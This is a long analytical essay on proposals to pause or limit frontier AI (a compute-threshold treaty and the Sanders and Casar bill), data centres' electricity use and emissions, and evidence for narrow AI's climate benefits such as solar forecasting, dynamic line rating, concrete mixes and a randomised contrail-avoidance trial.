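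The treaty would prohibit training that uses more than 10²⁴ operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval and monitoring, and below 10²² they would need neither. A small model that reads X-rays or forecasts electricity demand could stay below the lower limit. A large model of chemistry or biology might not, and above 10²⁴ it would need a special exemption, even if its purpose were harmless. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit.

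Inspectors would also have to know where the chips are. The treaty would ban anyone from keeping more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. A university could still run permitted models on a bigger cluster, but only in a building open to inspectors. The researchers say the treaty would restrict only research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. But some techniques that improve general models also improve specialised ones, so medical AI could lose some advances.

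They admit that the treaty would mean forgoing beneficial AI capabilities, giving up the American lead and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. The medical losses could also be very large. They want to stop before anyone builds an AGI that can automate AI research, which might also be able to do much of a biologist's work. Existing medical AI would stay in use, but the treaty would postpone, perhaps for decades, the kind of system that Amodei expects to produce the great cures. They accept these losses because they regard even a 10% chance of human extinction as intolerable. They also acknowledge that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist.

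The objection about safety research applies more strongly to a halt than to pacing. Under a halt, researchers could study only existing models and new ones below the limit. If alignment requires experiments on much stronger systems, the halt might never meet its condition for ending.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

The attack on Hugging Face also helped prompt this bill, and Sanders cited the attack in his announcement. Several AI company employees support the bill, including an OpenAI safety researcher, but Cappelletti reports that it is unlikely to pass Congress.

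The bill would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). That threshold is ten times the treaty's upper limit, so developers could still build a model the size of DeepSeek-R1. The pause would start at once and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before releasing a model to the public.

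Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about the "medical breakthroughs" the technology could bring. Yet Sanders and Casar list no exemption for medicine or science in their one-page summary. A narrow medical system would escape the pause only because it is small. It could still fall under a separate part of the bill, which forbids "precursor" traits, including the capacity to "uplift" the design of biological weapons. A model that helps chemists and biologists design drugs might also help someone design a toxin, so its legality could depend on how much help counts as uplift. An explicit rule for medical research, with controls on who may use such models, would protect patients better than a size limit does.

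Some people in the technology industry object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Casar replies that no other industry sets its own safety rules according to its tolerance for risk. That is a good answer to companies that prefer voluntary promises, but it does not address foreign competition. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but the domestic pause would not depend on either. If China's developers needed only six to twelve months to catch up, and the new department took longer than that to hire staff and write rules, the United States would lose its lead before the pause ended.

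## The case for limiting data centres on climate grounds

Many opponents of data centres have a more immediate complaint than Amodei's, which is that AI is adding to electricity demand while countries are trying to burn less coal and gas. That would be a problem even if AI never escaped human control. These opponents also reject the reply that AI will one day save more carbon than it emits, because nobody can yet count on those savings.

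### Electricity use and emissions

Joshi (2026), in *The AI Climate Hoax*, a report for the campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels, starts from IEA figures that data centres used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and that their consumption had grown four times as fast as the total since 2017. In April 2026, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* put their consumption in 2025 at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours). That is 17% more than the year before, which implies about 415 TWh in 2024. Consumption at AI-focused data centres rose by 50%.

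Data centres used about 1.7% of the world's electricity in 2025, based on the global total of 28,600 TWh in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). The agency expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the total. Their effect is larger in the United States, where they caused about half of the growth in electricity consumption in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*.

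This happened even though the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. A simple text query now typically uses less electricity than a television running for the same time. But people have moved on to video generation, step-by-step reasoning and agents, which can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. If a task becomes ten times more efficient and people replace it with one that uses a thousand times as much energy as the improved version, consumption still rises a hundredfold.

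Estimates of the resulting emissions depend on what they include. In April 2025 the IEA put data centres' emissions at about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, counting only their electricity. The insurer Allianz's *Code, carbon, kilowatts* gives 286 million tonnes for 2025, including 218 million from electricity and 66 million from making hardware and constructing buildings. Allianz calls this 57% more than the IEA's estimates suggest, but much of the gap comes from differences in what the figures cover. If the IEA's figure had grown by 17% along with electricity use, it would be about 210 million tonnes, close to Allianz's number for electricity. Most of the remaining difference comes from hardware and construction.

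Allianz attributes 43 to 60 million tonnes of data centres' emissions to AI, less than 0.2% of the world's carbon dioxide from burning fuel. The rest of data centres' emissions come from other work, such as storing files and streaming video. AI's small share is the strongest argument against calling it a climate disaster. People who call it one answer that emissions need to fall, and the IEA lists data centres among the few sectors whose emissions will rise up to 2030. Allianz expects AI's share of data-centre electricity, now 15% to 20%, to approach 40% by then.

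How far emissions rise depends mainly on how clean the grid is. Allianz projects 643 million tonnes in 2030 if electricity gets no cleaner and 329 million if governments decarbonise it ambitiously. The difference is larger than the current footprint of data centres.

### Gas plants and missed targets

In the United States, data centre developers who do not want to wait for a grid connection are planning their own gas plants. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 gigawatts of onsite gas capacity could power data centres by 2030, most of it in the United States. These plants have to be oversized by 30% to 70% to supply power reliably, because an AI data centre's demand can swing by more than half within a second. Only about a fifth of the projects that the IEA tracks by satellite have begun clearing land or building, so many may never be built.

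Opponents worry about these plants partly because they last for decades. If demand for AI is lower than expected, the owner of a new gas plant will still want to sell its power. Utilities are also keeping old plants open. Joshi cites Duke Energy's plan to run several coal plants in the Carolinas into the late 2030s. Data centres are one of the main reasons for that decision.

Joshi also compares the emissions of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta with their own targets, and concludes that most major technology companies are moving away from theirs. Google, for example, aims to halve its emissions between 2019 and 2030. In 2024 they were more than 50% above the 2019 level, so it would have to cut them by about two thirds in six years to meet that target.

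The companies report lower emissions than their electricity physically produces, because accounting rules let them deduct renewable power that they pay for elsewhere. A company that buys certificates from a distant solar farm may report almost no emissions from electricity, even if its data centre runs on gas at night. Joshi finds that most of the companies are falling further behind the target even after these deductions. The purchases can still help the climate if they lead to new wind and solar farms. Technology companies signed around 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

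### AI in oil and gas extraction

Data centres may also raise emissions through the work customers use them for. Joshi notes that fossil fuel companies use AI to streamline exploration and increase extraction, but does not estimate how much extra oil and gas this produces.

AI can increase oil use by making extraction cheaper. If software helps a company choose better drilling sites, the company drills fewer dry wells, and some fields that would have lost money become profitable. The extra supply lowers the price of oil, so people burn more of it. Consumption rises by less than the new fields' output, because the lower price also drives some other producers out of the market.

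Even a modest increase in oil production due to AI could add more emissions than running AI does. Suppose that AI let producers extract an extra million barrels a day, about 1% of world output, and that half of this replaced oil from elsewhere. Burning a barrel releases roughly 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so emissions would rise by nearly 80 million tonnes a year, more than Allianz attributes to AI's own operation and hardware. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why counting data centres' electricity use can miss an important part of AI's effect on the climate. Slowing frontier AI would probably do little to prevent these extra emissions, since narrow AI can interpret surveys of underground rock.

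### An audit of the industry's climate claims

Technology companies often defend their energy use by pointing to emissions that AI could prevent. To examine how well they support this defence, Joshi spent September and October 2025 collecting 154 written claims that AI reduces emissions. The claims came from eight prominent sources: two chapters of an IEA report, a research article by Nicholas Stern and colleagues, four Microsoft documents and Google's sustainability report. Joshi sorted each claim by the type of AI involved and the best evidence the source cited for it.

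Of the 154 claims, 150 (97%) concerned what Joshi calls traditional AI, such as software that predicts wind or interprets satellite images. The other four concerned consumer generative AI, meaning general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and all came from a 2023 Microsoft playbook. Yet generative AI uses most of the power. Joshi cites Schneider Electric scenarios in which it consumes 6 to 14 times as much electricity as traditional AI in 2030. David Rolnick, a researcher who has long promoted machine learning for climate work, draws the same distinction in a comment Joshi quotes: "We can have the former without the latter."

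The evidence was often thin. Of the claims, 26% cited published academic research, 29% cited corporate publications, and 36% cited nothing. Google had said that AI could cut global emissions by 5% to 10% by 2030. Joshi traced this figure to a 2021 blog post by the consulting firm BCG, which had extrapolated it from its experience with clients. Google also reported that a tool for mapping sunny roofs would help its partners avoid 6 million tonnes of emissions, about 6,000 times the emissions from running the tool. But that figure was the total saving from the solar panels, many of which people might have installed without the tool.

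This is campaign research, and its percentages need some care. Half the sources come from Microsoft, so they do not represent the whole industry. The "traditional" category includes 17 claims whose type was unclear, as well as narrow-purpose generative models, such as one that proposes new chemical structures. A broader definition of generative AI would have lowered the 97% figure. Joshi also counted claims, not tonnes of emissions, and did not test the economic models behind the largest estimates of AI's benefits. A claim without a citation may still be true. Joshi did publish the full list of claims, so anyone can check how they were sorted.

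The audit is persuasive on the narrower point that a company cannot justify a data centre for chatbots by citing the emissions saved by a small wind-forecasting model, unless the chatbots also reduce emissions or help to pay for the forecasting.

### Politics as the obstacle

In *Artificial Intelligence Won't Solve Climate Change*, Dotson (2026) goes further and questions whether better technology is what the climate needs most. Samuel Dotson models energy systems for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. He argues that solar panels and wind turbines are already cheap and that governments have plenty of analysis to guide them. In his view, fossil fuel interests and a lack of political will have held up progress, and AI cannot build the coalitions or win the votes needed to overcome them.

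Delaying emissions cuts to wait for AI also adds to warming, because warming depends on cumulative emissions. A country that cut its emissions in a straight line to zero over 25 years would emit as much in total as it does in 12.5 years at today's rate. If it waited ten years for a breakthrough and then cut to zero over the remaining 15, it would emit 17.5 years' worth, or 40% more. In Dotson's two scenarios, acting late leads to more than four times the emissions, but that ratio depends heavily on how steeply emissions fall in each.

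The argument is strong against anyone who would delay climate policy until AI improves, but weaker against Beebe and others who would install today's technology while using AI to improve it. Politics and technology are also less separate than Dotson suggests. He credits falling costs with making renewables one of the fastest-growing sources of energy, and a policy that costs voters less is easier to pass.

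Dotson's group also modelled how the United States would meet new electricity demand from data centres. Under current policies, most of the power would come from gas. With strong clean energy policies, most could come from sources such as wind and solar, even with a large build-out of data centres. This finding supports his view that policy matters most, but weakens the case for stopping data centres altogether.

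### Moratoria on new data centres

In July 2026, New York became the first American state to pause large data centres, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order halting new projects that need more than 50 megawatts. *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) gives the length of the pause as one year. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that officials will use the time to study how data centres affect the grid, water, air quality and the state's climate goals. The wider package would make developers contribute to grid upgrades.

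Fourteen state legislatures have considered bills to restrict new data centres. Maine's legislators approved a moratorium before New York acted, but Maine's governor vetoed it. Local governments have been faster. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction.

Legislators' attitudes have changed quickly. Bernard (2026), who tracks bills for an environmental justice group, found in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* that only 11% of those in the 2026 sessions would introduce or increase incentives for data centres, down from over 32% of the previous set of bills. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that in December New York's legislature was sending the governor another bill with strict rules for data centres.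 In March, Sanders proposed a federal moratorium that would apply nationwide and cover some smaller sites.

A moratorium gives officials time to decide who should pay for new power lines and what kind of power a data centre may use. Whether it lowers emissions depends on where the developer goes instead. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 0.88 TWh. By Allianz's figures, generating that electricity would emit about 340,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide on the average American grid, more than 520,000 in India and less than 27,000 in Norway. A local pause could therefore raise global emissions if it pushed a project from a clean grid to a dirty one. Turner Lee and West argue in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* that governments still need to hold the companies accountable.

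### How much energy a slower frontier would save

How much electricity a slowdown in frontier AI would save depends on how much of it goes into making new models. Companies use computing power for research experiments, for the final training runs that produce the models they release, and for answering users' requests.

A final training run uses surprisingly little electricity by the standards of the industry. Take a run of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. Assume that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling:

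Chip time = 10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds

Energy = 2.5 × 10¹¹ s × 1.4 kW ÷ 3,600 s per hour ≈ 9.7 × 10⁷ kWh ≈ 0.1 TWh

A training run that uses 0.1 TWh of electricity would emit about 37,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide on the average American grid. The world's data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, more than 4,000 times as much electricity as the run. At their 2025 rate, they use 0.1 TWh in less than two hours.

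Many leading models need less than this. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns by practising tasks. A reply to that post notes that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models. But even a run five times as large would use only about 0.1% of a year's data-centre electricity.

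The electricity used for experiments is harder to estimate because companies don't publish how they divide their computing power, but a rough upper range is possible. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and guesses that the AI laboratories at Google and Meta had about another 15%. If AI accounts for 15% to 20% of data-centre electricity, and electricity use is proportional to computing power, these five developers used between 25 and 44 TWh in 2025. If half of that went into training and experiments, stopping all training and experiments would save 13 to 22 TWh, which is less than 5% of data-centre electricity use and less than 0.1% of the world's.

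A real slowdown would save less, because pacing would let most research continue and a company with idle chips would probably use them to serve more customers. Even if the chips stayed off, growth in demand from data centres at the 2025 rate would cancel a 5% saving in under four months.

A slowdown could save more by discouraging investment. New abilities create new uses for AI, and companies build data centres because they expect people to pay for those uses. If a one-year slowdown delayed all data-centre growth by a year, data centres would use about 830 TWh in 2030 instead of 950. This is a generous estimate, because AI servers account for only about half of the expected growth and much of their work would be running models that already exist. People might also use those models more widely during a slowdown, as many of its supporters hope.

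### Why an energy limit is a poor safety rule

A limit on data centres would not reliably slow the most dangerous work either. With the same assumptions about chips, a company could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days on about 32,000 chips drawing 45 megawatts, just under New York's threshold for new sites. It could also use a data centre it already has. If electricity ran short, the company could serve fewer customers and keep training.

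Safety proposals increasingly rely on measures other than electricity use. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a suggestion from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies set common limits based partly on how well a model predicts text. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Such limits would not restrict how many gas-powered data centres a company could build.

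The two policies overlap more if they are strict and last for years. A permanent worldwide ban on new data centres would eventually leave researchers short of chips for experiments, but it would also limit the AI available to hospitals and grid operators. Requiring new clean power for each data centre would address emissions more directly. It would do little to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, because a data centre can train a dangerous model on wind power just as well as on gas.

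## How AI could lower the energy and emissions cost of decarbonising

Joshi's audit found that companies often give little support for their claims that AI lowers emissions, but there is good evidence for some of the uses behind those claims. Several could reduce the energy used and the emissions produced in building a clean energy system. How much this would help depends on how large that energy use and those emissions are.

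### The size of the cost

Slameršak and colleagues estimate that the transition would produce 70 to 395 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, with an average of 195 billion. That average equals about five years of world emissions at the 2021 rate and would add roughly 0.1 °C of warming. The estimates include emissions from the fuel that mines, refineries and power plants burn to keep running. The extra emissions from the early burst of construction are much smaller. In the pathway where energy use grows most, the energy system emits 1 billion tonnes a year more in the 2020s than it did in 2006–2015, less than 3% of the world's carbon emissions in 2020.

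To measure the energy cost, they use the energy return on investment (EROI):

EROI = energy delivered to society / energy used to supply it

In the 2020s the energy system consumes about 14% of the world's final energy on average, so its EROI is 0.86 / 0.14, or about 6. The energy left for each person falls by 10% to 34% at some point in the pathways, mainly because they assume people will use energy more efficiently, and only partly because new equipment takes more energy to build.

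*A key feedback loop* (Daehn, Allanore and Olivetti, 2024) covers only the energy and emissions from building low-carbon power plants and the grid. It multiplies the capacity in an IEA net-zero scenario by the steel, concrete, aluminium, copper and silicon needed per unit of capacity, then adds up the energy needed to make and assemble everything. It estimates that construction would emit between 8 and 32 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050, excluding storage and plants for making hydrogen and biofuels. In the most demanding decade, construction would use up to 22 exajoules of energy a year. The energy industry already uses about 38 exajoules a year, mostly to extract and process fossil fuels.

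This narrower estimate is better for judging AI that helps people build equipment. Farnsworth and Gencer (2024), in *The elephant in the room*, warn that planners who ignore embodied emissions will never reach carbon neutrality. But individual machines offset their embodied emissions quickly. *Material Limits Impact Infrastructure Plans*, an article from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, estimates that a wind turbine does so in six to twelve months.

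A simple formula shows where AI could help:

Embodied emissions = amount of equipment × material per unit × emissions per tonne of material

Better forecasts could reduce the amount of equipment needed, better designs could reduce the material in each unit, and better factories could reduce the emissions from each tonne of material. If AI cut all three by 10%, embodied emissions would fall by 27%. On the highest estimate from Daehn and colleagues, that would save about 9 billion tonnes of emissions over three decades, which is roughly what the world emits from burning fuel in three months. AI could therefore easily save more by bringing clean power into use sooner than by reducing the emissions from building it.

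### Forecasting supply and demand

Grid operators have to keep electricity supply and demand equal at every moment. When cloud crosses southern England, solar output drops and other sources have to make up the difference. Britain's operator therefore keeps reserve power ready, often from flexible gas plants, as The Engineer's *AI tool to boost National Grid ESO solar forecasts* explains. A gas plant held in reserve at part load burns fuel even if the cloud never arrives.

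The non-profit company Open Climate Fix built a tool called Quartz Solar to reduce this uncertainty. It uses satellite images, weather forecasts and past generation to predict solar output over the coming hours. Control room staff at the National Energy System Operator (NESO) use the predictions to decide how much reserve to buy. During development, NESO found that the best version had an average error of 233 megawatts for forecasts up to two hours ahead, compared with 650 megawatts for the operator's 2021 model. A later version was over 40% more accurate than an existing forecast up to eight hours ahead, according to NESO's *PV Nowcasting*.

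A rough calculation shows what such an improvement could do. Suppose that forecast errors follow a bell curve and the operator wants enough reserve to cover 99.5% of shortfalls:

Reserve = 2.58 × 1.25 × average error

The factor of 1.25 converts the average error into a standard deviation, assuming the errors follow a normal distribution. The operator would need about 2,100 megawatts of reserve for solar with the old model and about 750 with the new one. The actual saving would be smaller because real errors don't follow that distribution exactly, and reserves also cover failed power plants and surges in demand.

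Open Climate Fix's *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* puts the savings at £30 million and 300,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. pv magazine's *AI powered solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs* (2025) also attributes the financial figure to Open Climate Fix, the developer. These savings are less certain than the gain in forecast accuracy, because nobody can observe how much reserve the control room would have bought with the old forecasts.

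Average accuracy can also mislead. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026), a comparison of models that predict electricity demand, shows that two models with similar average errors can require substantially different reserves. The operator has to prepare for the worst hours, so a model that is usually accurate but occasionally predicts far too little demand may be a poor choice. Simulations in *Learning-Augmented Power System Operations* (2025) show that a less accurate forecast can even lead to lower running costs, because errors in the two directions have different costs. More solar power than forecast may only go to waste, while less than forecast may force an operator to start an expensive plant. Engineers can therefore train a forecasting model to minimise the cost of the decisions based on its forecasts.

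Most of these models are narrow and small. One of the demand models has 2.5 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, while Rolnick estimates that systems such as ChatGPT have around a trillion. Some forecasters start from a broader model. *A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid* (2025) describes how researchers adapted a weather model with 1.5 billion parameters to the network of Hydro-Québec, a Canadian utility. The adapted model reduced the error in wind speed forecasts by 15% and also predicted ice on turbines and power lines. It can do many weather tasks, but it is still narrow AI.

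Better forecasting reduces fuel use more than it reduces the need to build backup capacity. It lets grid operators run fewer gas plants on standby, and Michalak and Platt (2026) add in *The Algorithmic Planet* that it helps operators charge batteries when renewable power is plentiful and discharge them at peak demand. That reduces the need for "peaker" plants, which run only during surges. But a country still needs enough backup to get through a cold, windless week, even if operators forecast it perfectly.

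### Getting more from existing power lines

A power line's capacity depends mainly on heat. Current warms the metal, which expands and sags towards the ground. Operators traditionally set a fixed limit that would be safe on a hot, still day, although wind usually cools the line and would let it carry more. Dynamic line rating replaces the fixed limit with one that follows the weather. The maximum safe current I is approximately

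I = √((C − S) / R)

where C is the rate at which the line loses heat at its highest safe temperature, S is the heat it absorbs from the sun, and R is its electrical resistance. If wind raised C − S by 50%, the line could safely carry about 22% more current.

Engineers can calculate the present limit from sensor readings and this physics, without AI. Machine learning helps predict the limit hours ahead, when operators decide which power plants to run. The model is narrow because it only has to predict local weather and the temperature of a wire.

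The IEA's *Electricity 2026* (2026) estimates that dynamic line rating can raise line capacity by 20% to 30% and takes one to two years to install. A new high-voltage line takes seven years or more. However, the agency expects the method to suit only 5% to 15% of the world's grid, and the extra capacity is not firm, meaning operators cannot always count on it. There may be none on a hot, still afternoon when air conditioning use is high. The method suits wind power better, because the wind that turns the turbines often also cools nearby lines.

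Getting more capacity from existing power lines is the clearest case of AI helping to avoid construction. Each line that a utility does not have to build saves steel, aluminium and concrete. RiEnergia, an Italian energy journal, reports that remote sensors and AI together could unlock up to 175 gigawatts of transmission capacity without new lines. That figure is an estimate of potential, and much of the gain would come from the sensors.

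### Planning and connection studies

More than 2,500 gigawatts of renewable, storage and large-demand projects are stuck in queues for a grid connection. Before a solar farm can connect, engineers simulate how it would affect the surrounding network, including what would happen if a nearby line failed. They may have to redo the work when a developer ahead in the queue drops out.

A machine-learning model could speed this up by learning to approximate the full simulation. Suppose a study covers 10,000 possible failures under 50 combinations of weather and demand, or 500,000 simulations. At one second each, they would take nearly six days. If a fast model picked out the riskiest 2%, simulating only those in full would take under three hours. Engineers would still have to test whether the model missed dangerous cases, because one missed failure could cause a blackout.

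General-purpose AI may be more useful for processing grid connection requests than for forecasting. The requests contain technical documents in many formats, and a language model can look for missing data or contradictions before an engineer reads them. In April 2025 PJM, the largest American grid operator, and Google agreed to develop AI tools for this work. Their announcement set out plans and gave no measured reduction in waiting times.

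Faster studies would help only where the study causes the delay. A project that needs a new substation would still have to wait for permits and transformers. The IEA estimates that changes to rules and technology could free enough capacity for 1,200 to 1,600 gigawatts of advanced projects. More than half of that would come from non-firm connections, which let a project connect sooner if it accepts limits on its output or consumption at busy times. A regulator can permit these agreements without AI, which supports Dotson's view that policy is often the obstacle.

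The climate benefit of a shorter queue could still be large. If 100 gigawatts of solar connected a year early and ran at 15% of capacity on average, it would generate about 130 terawatt-hours in that year. If this electricity replaced gas power that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, it would avoid about 50 million tonnes of emissions, well over 100 times the developer's estimate of what Britain's solar forecasts save.

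### Cement and steel

Making cement emits about 1.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and making steel about 3.7 billion, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Future Demand for Electricity Generation Materials Under Different Climate Mitigation Scenarios*. Wind turbines, dams and pylons need both materials. The simplest use of AI is to run existing plants better. Software can predict how a cement kiln will respond to a change in fuel or air flow, so operators can use less heat without spoiling the product. The IEA puts the saving from a better fuel mix at just over 2%, which is modest partly because such plants already try to save fuel.

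Saving fuel also leaves a large part of cement's emissions untouched. *The zero-emissions resource pool*, a study of construction materials, points out that even electric heat would not stop emissions from the chemical reactions themselves. In cement, the main reaction turns limestone into lime:

CaCO₃ → CaO + CO₂

Carbon dioxide makes up 44% of limestone's mass. If fuel caused 40% of a plant's emissions, a 2% saving in fuel would cut its total emissions by only 0.8%.

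Using less cement would cut both kinds of emissions. In 2022, researchers at Meta and the University of Illinois trained a narrow generative model on about a thousand known concrete mixes. The model proposed recipes that should be strong enough with a smaller carbon footprint. They tested five of these in a laboratory, and a concrete supplier adapted them for a Meta data centre in Illinois. Meta put the reduction in carbon at about 40%. But such recipes often replace cement with coal ash or blast-furnace slag, which will both become scarcer as coal plants and blast furnaces close.

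Factories that make steel by melting scrap in electric furnaces can make similar savings. The scrap varies from batch to batch, so operators often make sure the steel is strong enough by adding more of an expensive alloy than it needs. A model trained on earlier batches can predict the steel's strength, so operators can add less.

Most of the world's steel, however, still starts as iron ore in a blast furnace. Daehn and colleagues estimate that this emits 1.7 to 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel. They describe an alternative, molten oxide electrolysis, which uses electricity to separate iron from oxygen. Its anode (the positive terminal) must withstand extreme heat and corrosion, and AI could help search for better materials. But the method would still need large new plants and plenty of clean electricity. In a scenario with a gradual shift to this and other electric methods,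 building the power system emits 7.8 billion tonnes by 2050 instead of 9.6 billion. The savings in the rest of the economy would be much larger, since it uses most of the steel.

### The gap between a predicted and a manufactured material

Batteries, solar cells and carbon capture depend on materials with unusual combinations of properties. A capture material, for example, has to hold carbon dioxide firmly enough to remove it from a gas but loosely enough to release it without much heat. Chemists can calculate some of these properties, but the calculations are slow. A neural network trained on past results can estimate the properties much faster, and chemists can use the estimates to choose which candidates to test in the laboratory.

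In 2023 Google DeepMind published GNoME, a narrow model that predicts whether a crystal would be stable or break down into other compounds. The company reported 2.2 million new structures and singled out about 380,000 as the most stable. In related work, researchers in California used a robotic laboratory to try to make 58 predicted compounds and reported making 41 in 17 days. Other chemists then re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials. Many of the products seemed to be known compounds in which atoms of different elements share positions at random, whereas the predictions had assumed a perfectly ordered crystal.

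A new, stable crystal may still be useless. A battery material also has to conduct ions, survive thousands of charges and work with the other parts of the cell. A solar material that performs well in the laboratory may decay in damp air. Factories also have to be able to produce any new material by the tonne at a price customers will pay.

Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used AI and conventional calculations to narrow 32 million candidates for a solid battery electrolyte to 18, then made and tested one that could use up to 70% less lithium. The search took days, but it didn't solve the separate problem of manufacturing a battery that lasts for years.

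The total time explains why faster searches can disappoint:

Total time = search time / k + time for testing and manufacture

Here k is how many times faster AI makes the search. If the search took two years and everything else took ten, making the search ten times faster (k = 10) would shorten the total from 12 years to 10.2. AI would save more time if it also improved the later stages, for instance by choosing better experiments or predicting how a cell will age.

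Solar panels and wind turbines have improved a great deal without newly discovered materials. Daehn and colleagues assume that whenever cumulative production doubles, the material in each unit of capacity falls by 20% for solar and 9% for wind. Three doublings would therefore nearly halve the material in each unit of solar capacity. These gains come from building and operating equipment, and Daehn and colleagues warn against waiting for carbon-free manufacturing. AI could help engineers learn more from each generation of equipment, but only once that generation has been built.

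### Geothermal wells and fusion plasma

Geothermal companies need hot rock with enough cracks for water to flow through it. Many good sites have no hot spring or steam vent to reveal them. A narrow model can use fault maps and measurements of gravity, temperature and water chemistry to estimate the chance that a site is worth drilling. If a test well costs $10 million and one in five succeeds, a company spends $50 million on average for each discovery. Raising the success rate to two in five cuts that to $25 million and saves the steel, cement and diesel that the extra failed wells would have used.

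Zanskar, which Beebe's firm backs, announced in December 2025 that drilling had confirmed a hidden geothermal system it had located in Nevada with the help of AI. A successful well is much stronger evidence than a map of promising places, but one discovery cannot show how often the method succeeds. A fair test would compare the method's record with that of geologists using the same data.

A tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion machine, has to keep adjusting its magnets to hold plasma hotter than the sun's core away from its walls. In 2022 DeepMind and researchers in Lausanne trained a neural network in a simulator and then let it control the 19 magnetic coils of a real tokamak. The network adjusted the coils' voltages thousands of times a second and held the plasma in several shapes. In 2024 a team led from Princeton used another narrow model at a tokamak in San Diego to predict a type of instability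 up to 300 milliseconds ahead and change the heating and the plasma's shape to avoid it.

These experiments tested AI on real machines, so they are more convincing than simulations alone, but their value for decarbonisation is still distant. Better plasma control solves only one of the problems facing a commercial fusion plant. The plant also needs walls that withstand years of radiation and a way to make its own fuel, and it has to sell power at a competitive price.

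### A field trial on transatlantic flights

The best field evidence for a climate use of AI comes from aviation. Aircraft exhaust can form contrails, the white lines behind a plane. In very cold air that is humid enough for ice to grow, contrails can spread into thin clouds that last for hours. These clouds trap heat that would otherwise escape to space. During the day they also reflect sunlight, which roughly cancels the warming, but at night they only trap heat. Michalak and Platt report that contrails account for about a third of aviation's climate impact, averaged over a century.

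Most flights cause little of the warming from contrails. About 5% of the distance that aircraft fly produces lasting contrails, and 15% of those contrails cause 80% of the warming. A plane can often avoid the worst areas by flying slightly higher or lower, if the airline knows where those areas will be.

*Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance* (Sankar, Dean and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this by Google, American Airlines, the flight-planning company Flightkeys and the non-profit Contrails.org. The trial ran for 17 weeks from January to May 2025, although Beebe's article in Heatmap News dates it to 2024. The team chose flights from the United States to Europe, which are mostly at night.

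The forecast came from a narrow model that Google had trained on satellite images of contrails. The model used weather forecasts to estimate the chance of a contrail at each point, and the team multiplied this chance by the average contrail warming for that place, season and time of day. Flightkeys' software then priced the expected warming at $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent and added it to its usual calculation of fuel and other costs. The software would therefore choose a detour that avoided 20 tonnes if it added no more than $1,000 to the other costs.

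Every two to three weeks, the team randomly assigned each route to the treatment or control group. It counted only flights whose ordinary plan had a forecast contrail impact of at least 10 tonnes, which left 1,232 treatment flights and 1,172 controls. For treatment flights, dispatchers (the staff who plan flights with the pilots) saw a contrail-avoiding plan beside the ordinary ones and could choose either. The team waited until the trial had ended to run software that matched contrails in satellite images to individual flights, so nobody could adjust the trial to improve the result.

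The table shows the reduction in observed contrails compared with the control group, after an adjustment for aircraft type.

| Flights | Number | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All treatment flights | 1,232 | 11.6% | 2.1% to 20.3% |
| Dispatcher released the contrail-avoiding plan | 190 | 29.5% | 9.7% to 46.0% |
| Aircraft also flew it as planned | 112 | 62.0% | 47.1% to 75.3% |

The 62% figure shows what avoidance can achieve when people carry it out, but the 112 flights were not a random sample. Dispatchers used the plans less when they were busy, and storms that keep them busy may also affect contrails. Sankar and colleagues therefore compared the route each plane flew with the ordinary plan for the same flight. This method relies on the forecast instead of satellite observations, and it gave a reduction of 49%, which also supports a large effect.

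The 11.6% figure is harder to interpret. Only 15.4% of treatment flights received a contrail-avoiding plan, and those flights produced 29.5% less contrail. Multiplying the two suggests that the plans lowered the group's total by about 4.5%. The rest of the difference came from treatment flights that kept an ordinary plan, which produced about 6% less contrail each than the control flights. Chance could explain this, as could differences in weather or aircraft between routes. A true effect of 4.5% would be within the reported range and is a more cautious estimate of what the voluntary scheme achieved.

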